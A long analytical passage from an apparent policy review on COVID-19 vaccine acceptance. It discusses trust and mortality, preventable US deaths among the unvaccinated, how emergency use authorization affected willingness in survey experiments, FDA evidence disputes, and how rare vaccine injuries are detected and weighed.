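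*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* addressed more of these rival explanations by comparing US counties and adjusting for income, inequality, age, race, health insurance, population density and the Republican share of the vote. Counties with more social trust still had lower mortality. This is probably the best evidence that trust is more than a stand-in for money or party, though counties can also differ in ways these adjustments miss.

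The effect of partisanship changed during the pandemic. *Vaccination, politics and COVID-19 impacts* shows that in the spring of 2020, cases and deaths were much more common in counties that gave Donald Trump few votes. These were mostly big cities, which the virus reached first. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, which follows individuals, found that politics became a consistent predictor of mortality only after 2020. It also cites earlier work in which Republicans died of COVID-19 at higher rates than Democrats, especially once vaccines were available. This timing suggests that vaccination decisions explain part of the gap. They can't explain all of the regional differences in deaths, because *COVID-19 mortality in the United States* finds large differences in excess deaths between regions from the beginning.

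Even where party did affect vaccination, "distrust" may be the wrong description. If a voter declined the vaccine because he trusted politicians who told him it was unnecessary, a campaign to raise trust in general would have done little to change his mind.

Measurement is another weakness. The country study measured trust in other people with a single survey question, whether "most people can be trusted." Respondents in one country may think of their own village, while those in another think of strangers. People in a one-party state such as Laos may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government.

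Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a government may earn trust by handling an epidemic well. Some of the surveys behind the country study date from as late as 2021, so their answers could reflect the pandemic. The county study and the 114-country study mostly avoid this problem by using answers from before 2020. To address the same problem, Leblang and colleagues tried to isolate the part of trust that comes from a country's past experience of influenza, on the theory that bad epidemics erode faith in institutions. But past influenza predicts trust only weakly. The usual test of strength gives about 7, and statisticians generally want at least 10. Past influenza might also affect vaccination directly, for instance by giving a country more practice with vaccines.

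Small changes in the sample or the period can change the result. *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?* looked at deaths in 35 countries up to November 2020 and found a clear link with trust in government and a weaker one with trust in other people, whereas the 177-country study found the stronger link with trust in other people. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that states with more trust in institutions had lower excess mortality in the first year, but that their mortality then rose more than elsewhere. This is poor evidence that trust did harm, because a correlation across only 16 states is unreliable and the states that escaped the first wave had more vulnerable people left to die later.

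Some countries did well without much trust. Peru had the lowest institutional trust of the 114 countries, yet it fully vaccinated more than three-quarters of its people, helped by a rule that adults show a vaccination card to enter indoor public places. China used compulsory lockdowns and quarantines to keep infections to about 1 per 1,000 people up to September 2021, against a world average of 433. Compulsion can evidently replace willingness for a time, though vaccine mandates had no significant link with coverage across the 114 countries. Governments may have turned to mandates where uptake was poor, which would hide any benefit. Peru's vaccinations also came too late for many people. By July 2022 the country had 631 reported deaths per 100,000 people, among the highest rates in the world.

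### US deaths that vaccination could have prevented

Estimates of deaths among the unvaccinated avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on a measure of trust. The most careful one for the United States, *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (Jia, Hanage and colleagues, 2023), covers the period from May 30, 2021, when vaccines had become readily available, to September 3, 2022.

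For each week and age group, the team took the COVID-19 death rate among unvaccinated people, subtracted the rate among people who had completed at least a first course of vaccine, and multiplied the difference by the number of unvaccinated people. Suppose that in one week unvaccinated people in their seventies die at a rate of 12 per 100,000 and vaccinated people of the same age at 2 per 100,000. If a million people of that age are unvaccinated, 100 of that week's deaths count as preventable. Adding up the weeks and ages gave 158,000 preventable deaths in 30 states and cities with 68% of the US population, which scales up to about 232,000 nationwide (range 214,000 to 250,000).

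That is nearly a fifth of the roughly 1.2 million COVID-19 deaths that the state comparison estimates for the US through the end of July 2022. It is also close to the number of deaths prevented among vaccinated US adults by the end of September 2021, which *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons* puts at 235,000.

An earlier estimate, which Jia and colleagues discuss, is higher, at 319,000. Both estimates come to about 20,000 deaths a month, but the higher one starts in January 2021 and so includes months when most Americans could not yet get a dose. The later starting date is better for a question about refusal.

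The estimate of 232,000 could be too high or too low. Unvaccinated people may have taken fewer precautions in general, in which case some of those deaths would have happened even with vaccination. But more unvaccinated people may also have already had the virus and gained some immunity, which would make the vaccine's benefit look smaller than it was for people who had never been infected. The calculation also leaves out transmission, so it doesn't count people who caught the virus from someone whose infection vaccination would have prevented.

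More importantly, the 232,000 deaths attributed to non-vaccination include those of people who went unvaccinated because of poor access, not distrust. In their state comparison, Bollyky and colleagues note that federal and state governments were slow to send mobile clinics and to supply the health centers where many poor Americans get their care. Only a quarter of states had specific plans at the outset to encourage vaccination in minority communities. Distrust therefore explains a large but unknown share of the deaths.

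The same study offers a rough way to separate the effects of access and willingness. Among states that voted Democratic in 2020, those with more doctors and fewer uninsured people had higher vaccination rates. Among states that voted Republican, more doctors and wider insurance made no detectable difference, although stronger health systems were associated with higher vaccination rates in the better-educated states. This suggests that access was not the main obstacle everywhere, and that better access helped mostly where people already wanted the vaccine.

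### Missing doses and missing takers

COVID-19 vaccines succeeded on a huge scale, whatever harm distrust did. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, from December 8, 2020. They fitted a model of the epidemic in each of 185 countries and territories to officially reported COVID-19 deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. Fitting the model to excess deaths instead, to allow for deaths missing from official counts, raises the estimate to 19.8 million, or 63% of the deaths expected without vaccines.

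The second run assumes that, without vaccines, people and governments would have behaved exactly as they did with them. But many countries lifted restrictions because they had vaccinated, and frightened people would probably have stayed at home more if no vaccine had come. The estimate is therefore likely to be too high. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) still bases its economic analysis on this estimate and keeps the same assumption.

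*Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower estimate of 2.5 million deaths prevented between 2020 and 2024, with a range from 1.4 to 4.0 million. In an interview in EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, Ioannidis said the earliest figures rested on "2021 speculations." The estimates differ by a factor of about six, which makes it hard to say precisely how much harm refusal did. But even the lowest figure implies that, despite hesitancy, enough people got vaccinated to save more than a million lives.

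The benefits depended heavily on where people lived. By December 2021, 68.8% of people in high-income countries had completed a first course, compared with 3.57% in low-income countries, where doses were so scarce that refusal could hardly lower the total. Watson and colleagues estimate how many more lives vaccination would have saved if every country had met the international coverage targets, and their estimate can be compared with the US figures. The second row comes from *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* (Vilches, Moghadas and colleagues, 2022), which modeled a rollout at half the actual pace.

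| What fell short, or might have | Period | Additional deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults went unvaccinated when doses were plentiful | May 2021 to September 2022 | 232,000 | Jia and colleagues |
| US rollout at half its actual pace (hypothetical) | December 2020 to June 2021 | 77,000 | Vilches and colleagues |
| Countries below the 20% COVAX target | December 2020 to December 2021 | 156,900 | Watson and colleagues |
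| Countries below the 40% WHO target | December 2020 to December 2021 | 599,300 | Watson and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The first compares the United States with a scenario in which every adult was vaccinated. The last compares 96 countries and territories with a scenario of only 40% coverage, so it understates the harm scarcity did there. The figures in the last two rows also depend on the same model as the 19.8 million figure and would be smaller if that model overstates the vaccines' effect. Missing doses caused only part of the shortfall, as hesitancy and weak delivery also contributed.

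Even so, the table suggests that distrust was not the main limit on vaccination worldwide in 2021. Most of the 599,300 deaths were in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, which were waiting for supplies. But distrust is hard to dismiss in a country with plenty of doses. The United States had an early and ample supply, yet it ranked 66th in the share of residents who completed a first course.

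### First doses and boosters

*Estimating the impact of vaccination on reducing COVID-19 burden* (Sah, Vilches and colleagues, 2022) reports that 69.7% of eligible Americans had completed a first course of vaccine by the end of March 2022. Fewer than one American in five took the updated booster offered that autumn. Most people who skipped it had accepted the vaccine at least once, so settled distrust of vaccines or the government can't explain their decision. Many had since caught the virus and recovered. Others may have disliked the side effects, or seen vaccinated friends fall ill and concluded that another dose would do little.

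Posts on the social media platform X suggest that opinion of the vaccines fell independently of opinion of governments. *Spatiotemporal trends in COVID-19 vaccine sentiments on a social media platform* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to classify seven million posts about COVID-19 vaccination. Among people who posted about it, the share who expressed acceptance fell from 56.0% in March 2021 to 33.4% in February 2022, as doses became plentiful, restrictions eased and reports of adverse events spread. The share who called the vaccines unsafe roughly doubled, from 9.6% to 18.9%. Yet expressions of distrust in government became less common during 2021. People who post about vaccines are not typical of a population, and satisfied people may have stopped posting, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how much public opinion changed. But if distrust of government had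 been driving the fall, expressions of that distrust should have become more common.

The study also compared 135 countries and territories. Trust in government was associated with greater vaccine acceptance on the platform but had no separate link with actual vaccination coverage, whereas trust in science did. A country with ten percentage points more trust in science had coverage about seven points higher. The comparison may slightly understate the role of trust in government, because the model already included expressed acceptance, through which such trust might affect coverage.

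The 232,000 deaths do not include any from skipping a booster, because Jia and colleagues counted anyone who had completed the first course as vaccinated. Preventable deaths had also fallen sharply by the time most boosters were on offer. Of the total, 144,000 came in the first six months, up to early December 2021, and only 11,400 in the last four, from May 2022. Low booster uptake is a warning for a defense that needs repeated doses, particularly if people lose interest before the danger has passed. It is weaker evidence about how people would respond to the first dose of a new vaccine against a disease to which nobody is immune.

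## Does emergency authorization make people less willing?

The first COVID-19 vaccines reached Americans under an emergency use authorization (EUA), which lets an unlicensed product be used in the US during an emergency, on less evidence than a license requires. In two survey experiments from 2020, an EUA lowered acceptance of a hypothetical vaccine by a few percentage points, and low efficacy lowered it much more. People could be less willing to take a vaccine offered after 100 days, because it would probably have an EUA and nobody would yet know how well it worked.

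### How an EUA differs from a license

Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses a vaccine, it normally expects large trials to show that the vaccine is safe and works. An emergency use authorization (EUA) needs less evidence but involves more officials. Congress created the power to issue EUAs in 2004, and the FDA first used it in 2005, for the military's anthrax vaccine.

FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out a process that starts outside the agency. First, a cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one. The Secretary of Defense can do this for an attack on US forces, the Secretary of Homeland Security for a domestic attack, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a threat to public health. The HHS Secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency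 authorizations. Neither step requires an actual attack or outbreak. ASPR's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization* (2026) cites a determination that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made in July 2026 about the risk of attacks on US forces.

FDA then judges each product case by case. The threat must be able to cause a serious or life-threatening disease, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and it must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective." To decide this, FDA can consider animal studies, laboratory results and the immune responses of volunteers, and the law sets no minimum trial size. If the agency has already reviewed the data, it can issue an EUA within hours or days.

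Recipients don't have to give the formal informed consent that a trial requires. But as far as circumstances allow, FDA must make sure they know that the product has only emergency authorization, what its significant benefits and risks are, how much about them is unknown, and what the alternatives are. They must also be told that they can refuse and what may happen if they do, although the President can remove that option for members of the armed forces. Telling people about the uncertainty just as they are deciding is honest, but it may put some of them off.

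An emergency use authorization ends when the HHS Secretary ends the declaration that allows it, or when FDA revokes it because the product no longer qualifies or to protect public health. The COVID-19 declarations have lasted more than six years. Those for medical devices expire on December 26, 2026, and the one for drugs and biological products expires on June 29, 2027, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026).

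The European Union instead used conditional marketing authorization, which is an actual license, valid for a year at a time. Regulators grant it on less complete data when a product meets an urgent need, and the company has to finish specified studies afterwards. The EU authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine this way on December 21, 2020, ten days after FDA issued its EUA, and relied on largely the same trial. The February 2021 survey behind the Imperial College forecast still found hesitancy in France and Germany, even though the vaccine was licensed there.

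### The disputes of 2020

FDA's early COVID-19 authorizations gave people some reason to doubt its independence. On March 28, 2020, it authorized two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for some hospitalized patients. President Trump had been promoting hydroxychloroquine, although no good trial had shown that it worked against COVID-19. FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after further studies suggested the drugs were unlikely to help and could harm the heart.

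On August 23, the day before the Republican convention, FDA authorized convalescent plasma, blood plasma from people who have recovered. Appearing with Trump, FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn claimed that plasma would have saved 35 of 100 people sick with COVID-19. The 35% was the relative difference in deaths between patients who got plasma with many antibodies and those who got plasma with few. If 10 in 100 patients would otherwise die, a reduction of that size would save three or four of them. Hahn corrected himself the next day.

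By then the argument had moved to vaccines. Trump suggested one might be ready by the election on November 3, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked states to prepare for distribution by November 1. In September, nine vaccine makers pledged not to seek authorization until large trials had shown their products were safe and effective. New York's governor said the state would review FDA's decisions itself. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of US adults who would definitely or probably get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, then rose to 60% in November. The disputes were probably not the only reason for the fall, but the legal route to a vaccine didn't change during this time, so the EUA process alone can't explain the fall.

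FDA responded by asking for much more than the "may be effective" standard requires. Its October guidance, published over White House resistance, required at least 50% efficacy in a large trial and at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half the participants. The follow-up rule made authorization before the election practically impossible. FDA also promised to put each vaccine before its outside advisers in public.

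On November 9, Pfizer announced that its vaccine was more than 90% effective, based on the first 94 cases in a trial with 43,538 participants. Pfizer did not apply for an EUA until later that month because the trial had not yet reached the safety milestone. The EUA, granted on December 11, was based on far stronger evidence than the law required, so it is a poor precedent for a vaccine authorized on immune responses alone.

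### What the label did in two experiments

Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, tried to separate the effect of an emergency use authorization (EUA) from the effects of a vaccine's other features. On July 9, 2020, they ran a conjoint experiment with 1,971 US adults, a method from market research in which people choose between products whose features vary at random. Each person saw five pairs of hypothetical vaccines and chose one or neither from each pair. The vaccines differed in seven features, including efficacy, country of origin, the risk of side effects, who recommended them, and whether they had an EUA or full approval.

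Because features were assigned at random, vaccines with an EUA and vaccines with full approval had, on average, the same mix of other features, so any difference in how often people chose them comes from the authorization. An EUA instead of full approval lowered the probability of choosing a vaccine by 3 percentage points. Efficacy of 90% instead of 50% raised it by 16 points, and a recommendation from the CDC instead of President Trump raised it by 9.

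These figures overstate the effect on uptake, because someone who picks a licensed vaccine over an authorized one still gets vaccinated. The team also asked how likely people would be to take each vaccine on its own, which is closer to the real decision. All three effects are smaller on that measure.

*Public attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination* (Kreps, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) reports a second experiment, run on October 29 and 30, 2020, just before the election. In it, 1,096 adults looked at seven vaccines, one at a time, and said whether they would take each one or go unvaccinated.

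| Change in the vaccine | July, choice between two | July, each vaccine alone | October, take it or go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUA instead of full approval | −3 points | −2 points | −7 points |
| 90% efficacy instead of 50% | +16 points | +9 points | +20 points |
| Recommended by the CDC instead of Trump | +9 points | +7 points | Not tested |

Kreps and colleagues suggest that promises of a very fast rollout, or news of adverse events in Britain, may have made people warier of an EUA by October. That is plausible after the summer's disputes, but the two experiments also used different questions about different sets of features, and the effect of efficacy grew as well. Kreps and colleagues equate the 7-point drop with about 23 million Americans, which is 7% of the whole population, including children. The survey covered only adults, and 7% of adults would be about 18 million.

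The EUA reduced willingness more among people who generally trust vaccines than among people who don't. Among those who considered vaccines extremely safe, it lowered willingness by 11 points. It made little difference to the people most likely to believe false claims about COVID-19 treatments. The label may matter most to people who usually rely on the normal approval process and notice when a vaccine has skipped part of it. They may be easier to reassure than committed opponents, but a vaccination campaign also needs them to accept the vaccine early.

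In July, an estimated 71% of people would have been willing to take a vaccine with 90% efficacy, five years of protection, few side effects, full approval and the CDC's recommendation. The figure was 40% for a vaccine near the bottom of the range, with 50% efficacy, an EUA and Chinese origin. The product and its backing made a large difference, but nearly three in ten people were unwilling to take even the more attractive vaccine. These answers concern hypothetical vaccines, and people may act differently when offered a real one.

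### What happened after the license

The FDA fully licensed the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for people aged 16 and over on August 23, 2021. In a KFF poll that June, about three in ten unvaccinated adults said that full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated. There is reason to treat that answer with caution, since two-thirds of adults in the same poll either thought the vaccines already had full approval or weren't sure.

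No lasting surge in vaccinations followed the license. First doses had been rising since July as the Delta variant spread, and they fell back during September. The license may have persuaded some people, but its effect is hard to isolate because the Pentagon and many employers began to require vaccination soon afterwards, and some people may have responded to both.

*COVID-19 vaccine uptake at six months post vaccine availability in Central Texas* quotes written answers from people who had refused the vaccine, which help explain why the license changed so little. One person wanted "years of testing for safety," and another wanted the vaccine to be around long enough for all its side effects to be known. A third had read the data that FDA received and disagreed with the agency's judgment of the risks and benefits. A license issued eight months after the EUA could not give the first two the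 time they wanted, and it depended on FDA's judgment, which the third already doubted.

Full approval has not guaranteed demand since then either. In August 2024, the FDA approved updated vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, and the CDC recommended vaccination for everyone aged six months and over. By the end of April 2025, only 23% of adults and 13% of children had received one of that season's vaccines, according to *Effectiveness of the 2024–2025 KP.2 COVID-19 vaccines in the United States*. Most Americans had some immunity by then, so this is weak evidence about demand for a vaccine against a new disease.

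### The argument over evidence in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, critics feared that politicians would push FDA to accept too little evidence. In May 2025, the agency's new leaders, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, argued that it had been accepting too little evidence for COVID-19 boosters. According to epocrates' *FDA shifts to risk-based COVID-19 vaccination strategy* (2025), they argued that most healthy people under 65 already have durable protection from infection and earlier doses, so recommending a yearly booster to everyone was too broad and may have damaged public trust. They proposed limiting approval to older and high-risk people and requiring placebo-controlled trials in healthy adults aged 50 to 64.

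Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist, answers them in CHOP's *Do we need more placebo controlled trials*. He agrees that trust has fallen but blames closures, proof-of-vaccination rules and the firing of people who refused vaccines. If he is right, better trials of boosters would address a complaint few people had. He also thinks the trials would be too small to add much to what observational studies of yearly vaccines have already found.

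Those studies mostly compare vaccination rates among patients who seek care and test positive for the virus with rates among similar patients who test negative. For the 2024–2025 vaccines, an early estimate of protection against hospitalization among US veterans was 68%. An estimate from two CDC networks, for people 65 and over and somewhat longer after vaccination, was 45%. *Interim Estimated Effectiveness of 2025-2026 COVID-19 Vaccines in Adults* also found protection, but acknowledges that vaccinated people may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they avoid infection. A randomized trial would remove that doubt. Makary and Prasad therefore have a fair scientific point about healthy adults, for whom the remaining benefit is small and hard to measure. Their claim that such trials would restore trust has much weaker support. In the conjoint experiments, people responded to the efficacy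 figure, but researchers did not vary the kind of study it came from.

HHS has gone further and announced placebo-controlled safety trials for all new vaccines. Caplan, Pasadyn and Mamo (2025) object in *Fool's-gold science* that such a rule would expose participants to avoidable risk. The objection is strongest when the placebo group would go without a proven vaccine. For a new pathogen, there would be no proven vaccine to withhold, and the main drawback of a placebo trial would be delay.

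FDA ended the COVID-19 vaccine EUAs on August 27, 2025. Its *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025) cites widespread immunity and the licensed alternatives for high-risk groups, and states that safety concerns were not the basis for the decision. RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (2025) reports that the licenses left out healthy people under 65, although HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said anyone could still choose a vaccine after consulting a doctor. FDA kept the same limits a year later, according to Dillinger's *FDA approves updated COVID-19 vaccines* (2026).

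The dispute has also reached other vaccines. In 2026, the FDA at first refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, and in June its scientists criticized the supporting data, as Alvarado (2026) reports in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*. The agency had approved the vaccine by August, but Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle for Moderna's potential blockbuster flu*, expects skepticism about mRNA to limit its use.

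### A vaccine without an efficacy trial

FDA would have to relax the safeguard it adopted in 2020 to meet the 100 Days Mission's deadline. With two doses three weeks apart, two months of follow-up after the second dose would end about 81 days after a participant's first. That would leave 19 days to design and make the vaccine, test it for basic safety, and give half of the trial's participants their first dose. A single-dose vaccine would leave about 40 days.

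The law would allow an EUA based on animal studies and immune responses, but neither conjoint experiment tested such a vaccine. Both gave a stated efficacy for every hypothetical vaccine, including those with an EUA. The drop of 2 to 7 points therefore measures the effect of the legal status when people already know how well the vaccine works, not the effect of missing evidence.

If people treat unknown efficacy like 50% efficacy, adding the two effects in the table gives a rough estimate for a 100-day vaccine. Its acceptance would be 11 points lower than that of a licensed vaccine with 90% efficacy on July's ratings of single vaccines, and 27 points lower on October's. In the earlier comparison of a fast and a slow vaccine, a 30-point gap in uptake was enough to cancel the fast vaccine's advantage, so a 27-point gap would cancel most of it. The real loss could be larger, since many people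 dislike an unknown risk more than a known one, or much smaller if the disease is killing people they know.

FDA encourages manufacturers to plan controlled trials that can run during an emergency, alongside an EUA or instead of one. While doses are scarce, a trial could offer them by lottery to people who would otherwise have to wait, so the comparison group would lose little by taking part. The first recipients would still have to decide without an efficacy figure, but officials could use the trial's results to give later recipients one, and efficacy was the most persuasive feature in both experiments.

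## How much harm from a countermeasure will people accept?

A trial may show within months how well a new vaccine works, but the vaccine's rarest harms appear only after very many people have taken it. During a dangerous epidemic, a vaccine that causes a severe side effect in 1 in 10,000 people usually prevents much more harm than it causes. Many people still refuse such a vaccine, because they give more weight to an injury from a vaccine than to the same injury from a disease. Since 1976, four kinds of rare vaccine injury have led governments to stop vaccination campaigns or limit who could get a vaccine.

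### Why mass campaigns always produce alarming reports

If 4% of 10 million people over 65 die in an ordinary year, that is 400,000 deaths, or about 7,700 a week. If a campaign injected all 10 million with harmless salt water on the same day, about 1,100 would die within a day and about 7,700 within a week. Reporters could easily find families whose grandmother had seemed well until the injection. The true number would be somewhat lower, because people who are already dying tend not to get vaccinated.

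Some people will also develop a rare disease soon after vaccination by coincidence. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) calculated that among 10 million vaccinated people, 7.71 would be expected to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome within six weeks by chance. In this syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves, causing weakness and sometimes paralysis.

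Safety agencies compare observed cases with expected ones to separate cause from coincidence. *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest* describes how Ontario does this. Analysts pick a condition and a period after vaccination, such as six weeks. They use the condition's usual rate to estimate how many cases the vaccinated group would have had in that period anyway, and they investigate if the actual number is higher.

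The method works best for conditions that are otherwise rare. Suppose a vaccine gives Guillain-Barré syndrome to 1 in 100,000 people. Among 10 million recipients, analysts would see about 108 cases instead of the expected 8, which is hard to miss. Suppose instead that the vaccine kills 1 in 100,000 recipients over 65. Among 10 million recipients of that age, about 46,000 would die in those six weeks anyway, and that number varies by chance by about 200 in either direction, so an extra 100 deaths would not show up.

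The expected number is also less certain than it looks. *Characterizing the incidence of adverse events of special interest for COVID-19 vaccines* estimated the usual rates of 15 conditions from the records of 126,661,070 people in eight countries, and found that the rates varied greatly by database, age and sex. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested comparisons with such rates on past vaccines. The comparisons missed at most 20% of real problems but wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of the outcomes that the vaccines do not cause. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the false alarms. An agency will therefore frighten people needlessly if it announces every signal at once, but if it waits for confirmation, it will look secretive whenever a signal turns out to be real.

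The number of reported side effects also depends on how hard people look for them. In October 2026, HHS announced an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). This could help, because doctors have probably reported too little in the past. But the number of reports would then rise even if vaccines were no more dangerous than before, and anyone comparing raw totals from year to year would see an alarming trend.

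### What a 100-day program cannot find

If none of *n* vaccinated people suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Pfizer gave its COVID-19 vaccine to about 22,000 people in its 2020 trial, which was enough to rule out only harms more common than about 1 in 7,000. Ruling out a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 people would take 300,000 vaccinated volunteers. A vaccine authorized on the immune responses of 3,000 people could injure 1 in 1,000 recipients without a single case having appeared in testing.

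Some harms take months to develop or be diagnosed, so a 100-day program ends before they appear, however many volunteers it enrolls.

A 100-day vaccine would therefore first be tested for rare harms during its rollout. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness* found that monitoring detected problems within one or two months when uptake was fast, but took up to nine months when it was slow. Fast uptake reveals harms sooner but exposes more people before they are detected. If 50 million people took a vaccine in the first month and it harmed 1 in 100,000, about 500 would be injured by the time anyone was sure of the problem. Vaccinating the people most at risk from the disease first would at least mean that those who took the unknown risk had the most to gain.

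### Weighing a rare injury against an epidemic

Suppose a vaccine severely harms 1 in 10,000 recipients, and that without it 3,000 of every 10,000 people would catch the disease. Of those 3,000, 15 would die if the disease had a fatality rate of 0.5%, and 300 would die if the rate were 10%. If the vaccine prevented 90% of these deaths, it would save 13 or 14 people for each one it severely harmed in the milder epidemic, and 270 in the deadlier one. These ratios usually understate the vaccine's benefit, since most severe side effects are not fatal.

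A vaccine against a pathogen as lethal as those biodefense planners fear would have to be very harmful to fail this test. With a milder disease, the answer can differ between groups. If only 0.01% of infected young adults die, the same epidemic would kill 0.3 of every 10,000 young adults, fewer than the vaccine would harm. For them, the decision depends on how bad the side effect is, how much nonfatal illness they would avoid, and whether vaccinating them would protect anyone else.

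Uncertainty about exposure matters even more before an attack. If the chance of an epidemic is 1 in 100, the expected deaths fall from 15 to 0.15 for the milder disease and from 300 to 3 for the more lethal one. Vaccinating everybody in advance would then do more harm than good against the milder disease and slightly more good than harm against the more lethal one. If people asked where the 1 in 100 came from, officials would have to say it was a guess.

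### Why people don't follow the sum

Many people consider causing harm worse than allowing equal harm. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children. Many would refuse a vaccine for their own child unless its risk of death was well below 10 in 10,000, even though a vaccine with any lower risk would make the child safer. Parents feel responsible when a vaccine they chose injures their child, in a way they may not when the child catches an infection.

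Two conjoint experiments on COVID-19 vaccines allow a rough estimate of how much extra weight people give to side effects. In the July 2020 experiment by Kreps and colleagues, cutting the risk of hospitalization or death from the vaccine from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raised the probability of choosing it by 7 percentage points. Raising efficacy from 50% to 90% had a little over twice that effect. When people judged each vaccine alone, the same cut in risk added 4 points, and efficacy again mattered a little over twice as much. Reducing the rate of mild side effects from 1 in 10 to 1 in 30 added only 2 points.

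*Which vaccine attributes foster vaccine uptake?* (Stöckli, Spälti and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 5,432 people in France, Germany and Sweden in the spring of 2021. The same cut in severe side effects raised people's stated likelihood of taking a vaccine by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Raising effectiveness from 55% to 95% added 0.89 points. Replacing a Chinese vaccine with a German one added 0.88, so country of origin mattered about as much as effectiveness and more than side effects, although the abstract ranks effectiveness and side effects as the strongest influences.

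In both experiments, efficacy rose by 40 percentage points. In the milder epidemic above, that would save 6 more people in every 10,000, while the cut in side effects would spare about 1. Someone who went by these numbers alone would value the gain in efficacy about six times as much as the cut in side effects. Respondents valued it two to three times as much, so they gave severe side effects at least double the weight that the numbers would justify. Some may have had good reason to, because a healthy 25-year-old had less to fear from the virus than the average person. The comparison also depends on the assumed epidemic, which the researchers did not describe to respondents.

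A safer vaccine mostly attracts people who already like vaccines. Stöckli and colleagues classed 25% of their respondents as vaccine hesitant, and these people showed no consistent preference for rarer side effects. They gave vaccines with 95% effectiveness an average rating of 4.62, lower than the 5.30 that strong supporters gave vaccines with 55% effectiveness. It made little difference to respondents in general whether 1 million or 100 million people had already taken the vaccine, but the experimenters had told them exactly how common severe side effects were. The first people offered a 100-day vaccine would have no such figure, so a long record of use might matter much more to them.

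### Four vaccine injuries and their consequences

**Swine flu vaccine, 1976.** In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new influenza virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and injections began on October 1. Within two weeks, three elderly people died after visiting the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Those deaths were coincidences of the kind described above, but the vaccine later caused roughly one additional case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 recipients. The government stopped the campaign in December, after about 45 million people had been vaccinated.

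The 1976 swine flu virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. The vaccine's 1 in 100,000 risk of causing Guillain-Barré syndrome would have been trivial in a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, but without an epidemic the vaccine had no benefit to outweigh that risk. The director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

About 30 million Europeans received the Pandemrix vaccine during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. In August 2010, some ten months after vaccination began, Finland and Sweden reported an unusual number of children and teenagers with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. Finnish researchers estimated one additional case per 16,000 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19. The estimate for English children was about one per 55,000 doses. By then the pandemic had turned out to be fairly mild, and in 2011 European regulators advised against using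 Pandemrix in people under 20 unless no alternative was available.

The 2021 experiment shows little sign of lasting damage to trust in Sweden, which had vaccinated about 60% of its population. Swedes rated vaccines slightly higher than Germans did and much higher than the French did, and they reacted to the risk of severe side effects exactly as much as Germans did. More than 80% of Swedes aged 12 and over later completed a first course of COVID-19 vaccine. People in a country with high trust can apparently remain willing to be vaccinated after a serious vaccine injury, though this is weaker evidence about countries that start with low trust.

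The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccines used in 2021 could cause dangerous clots combined with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. In Britain, about 15 per million people developed this condition after a first dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and about 20 per million among those under 50. Nearly one in five of those affected died. The rate for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in the United States was 3 or 4 per million.

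The benefit of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine depended on age and exposure. In April 2021, the Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge compared the clotting cases the vaccine would cause with the intensive care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks. When infections were low, vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 cases of clotting. For people in their sixties, the figures were 14.1 and 0.2. When infections were high, the benefit for people in their twenties rose to 6.9 admissions, with the same 1.1 cases of clotting. Britain and Denmark made different but defensible decisions on the same evidence. Britain offered adults under 30 a different vaccine and later extended this to those under 40. Denmark, with few infections and other vaccines on order, stopped using AstraZeneca's altogether.

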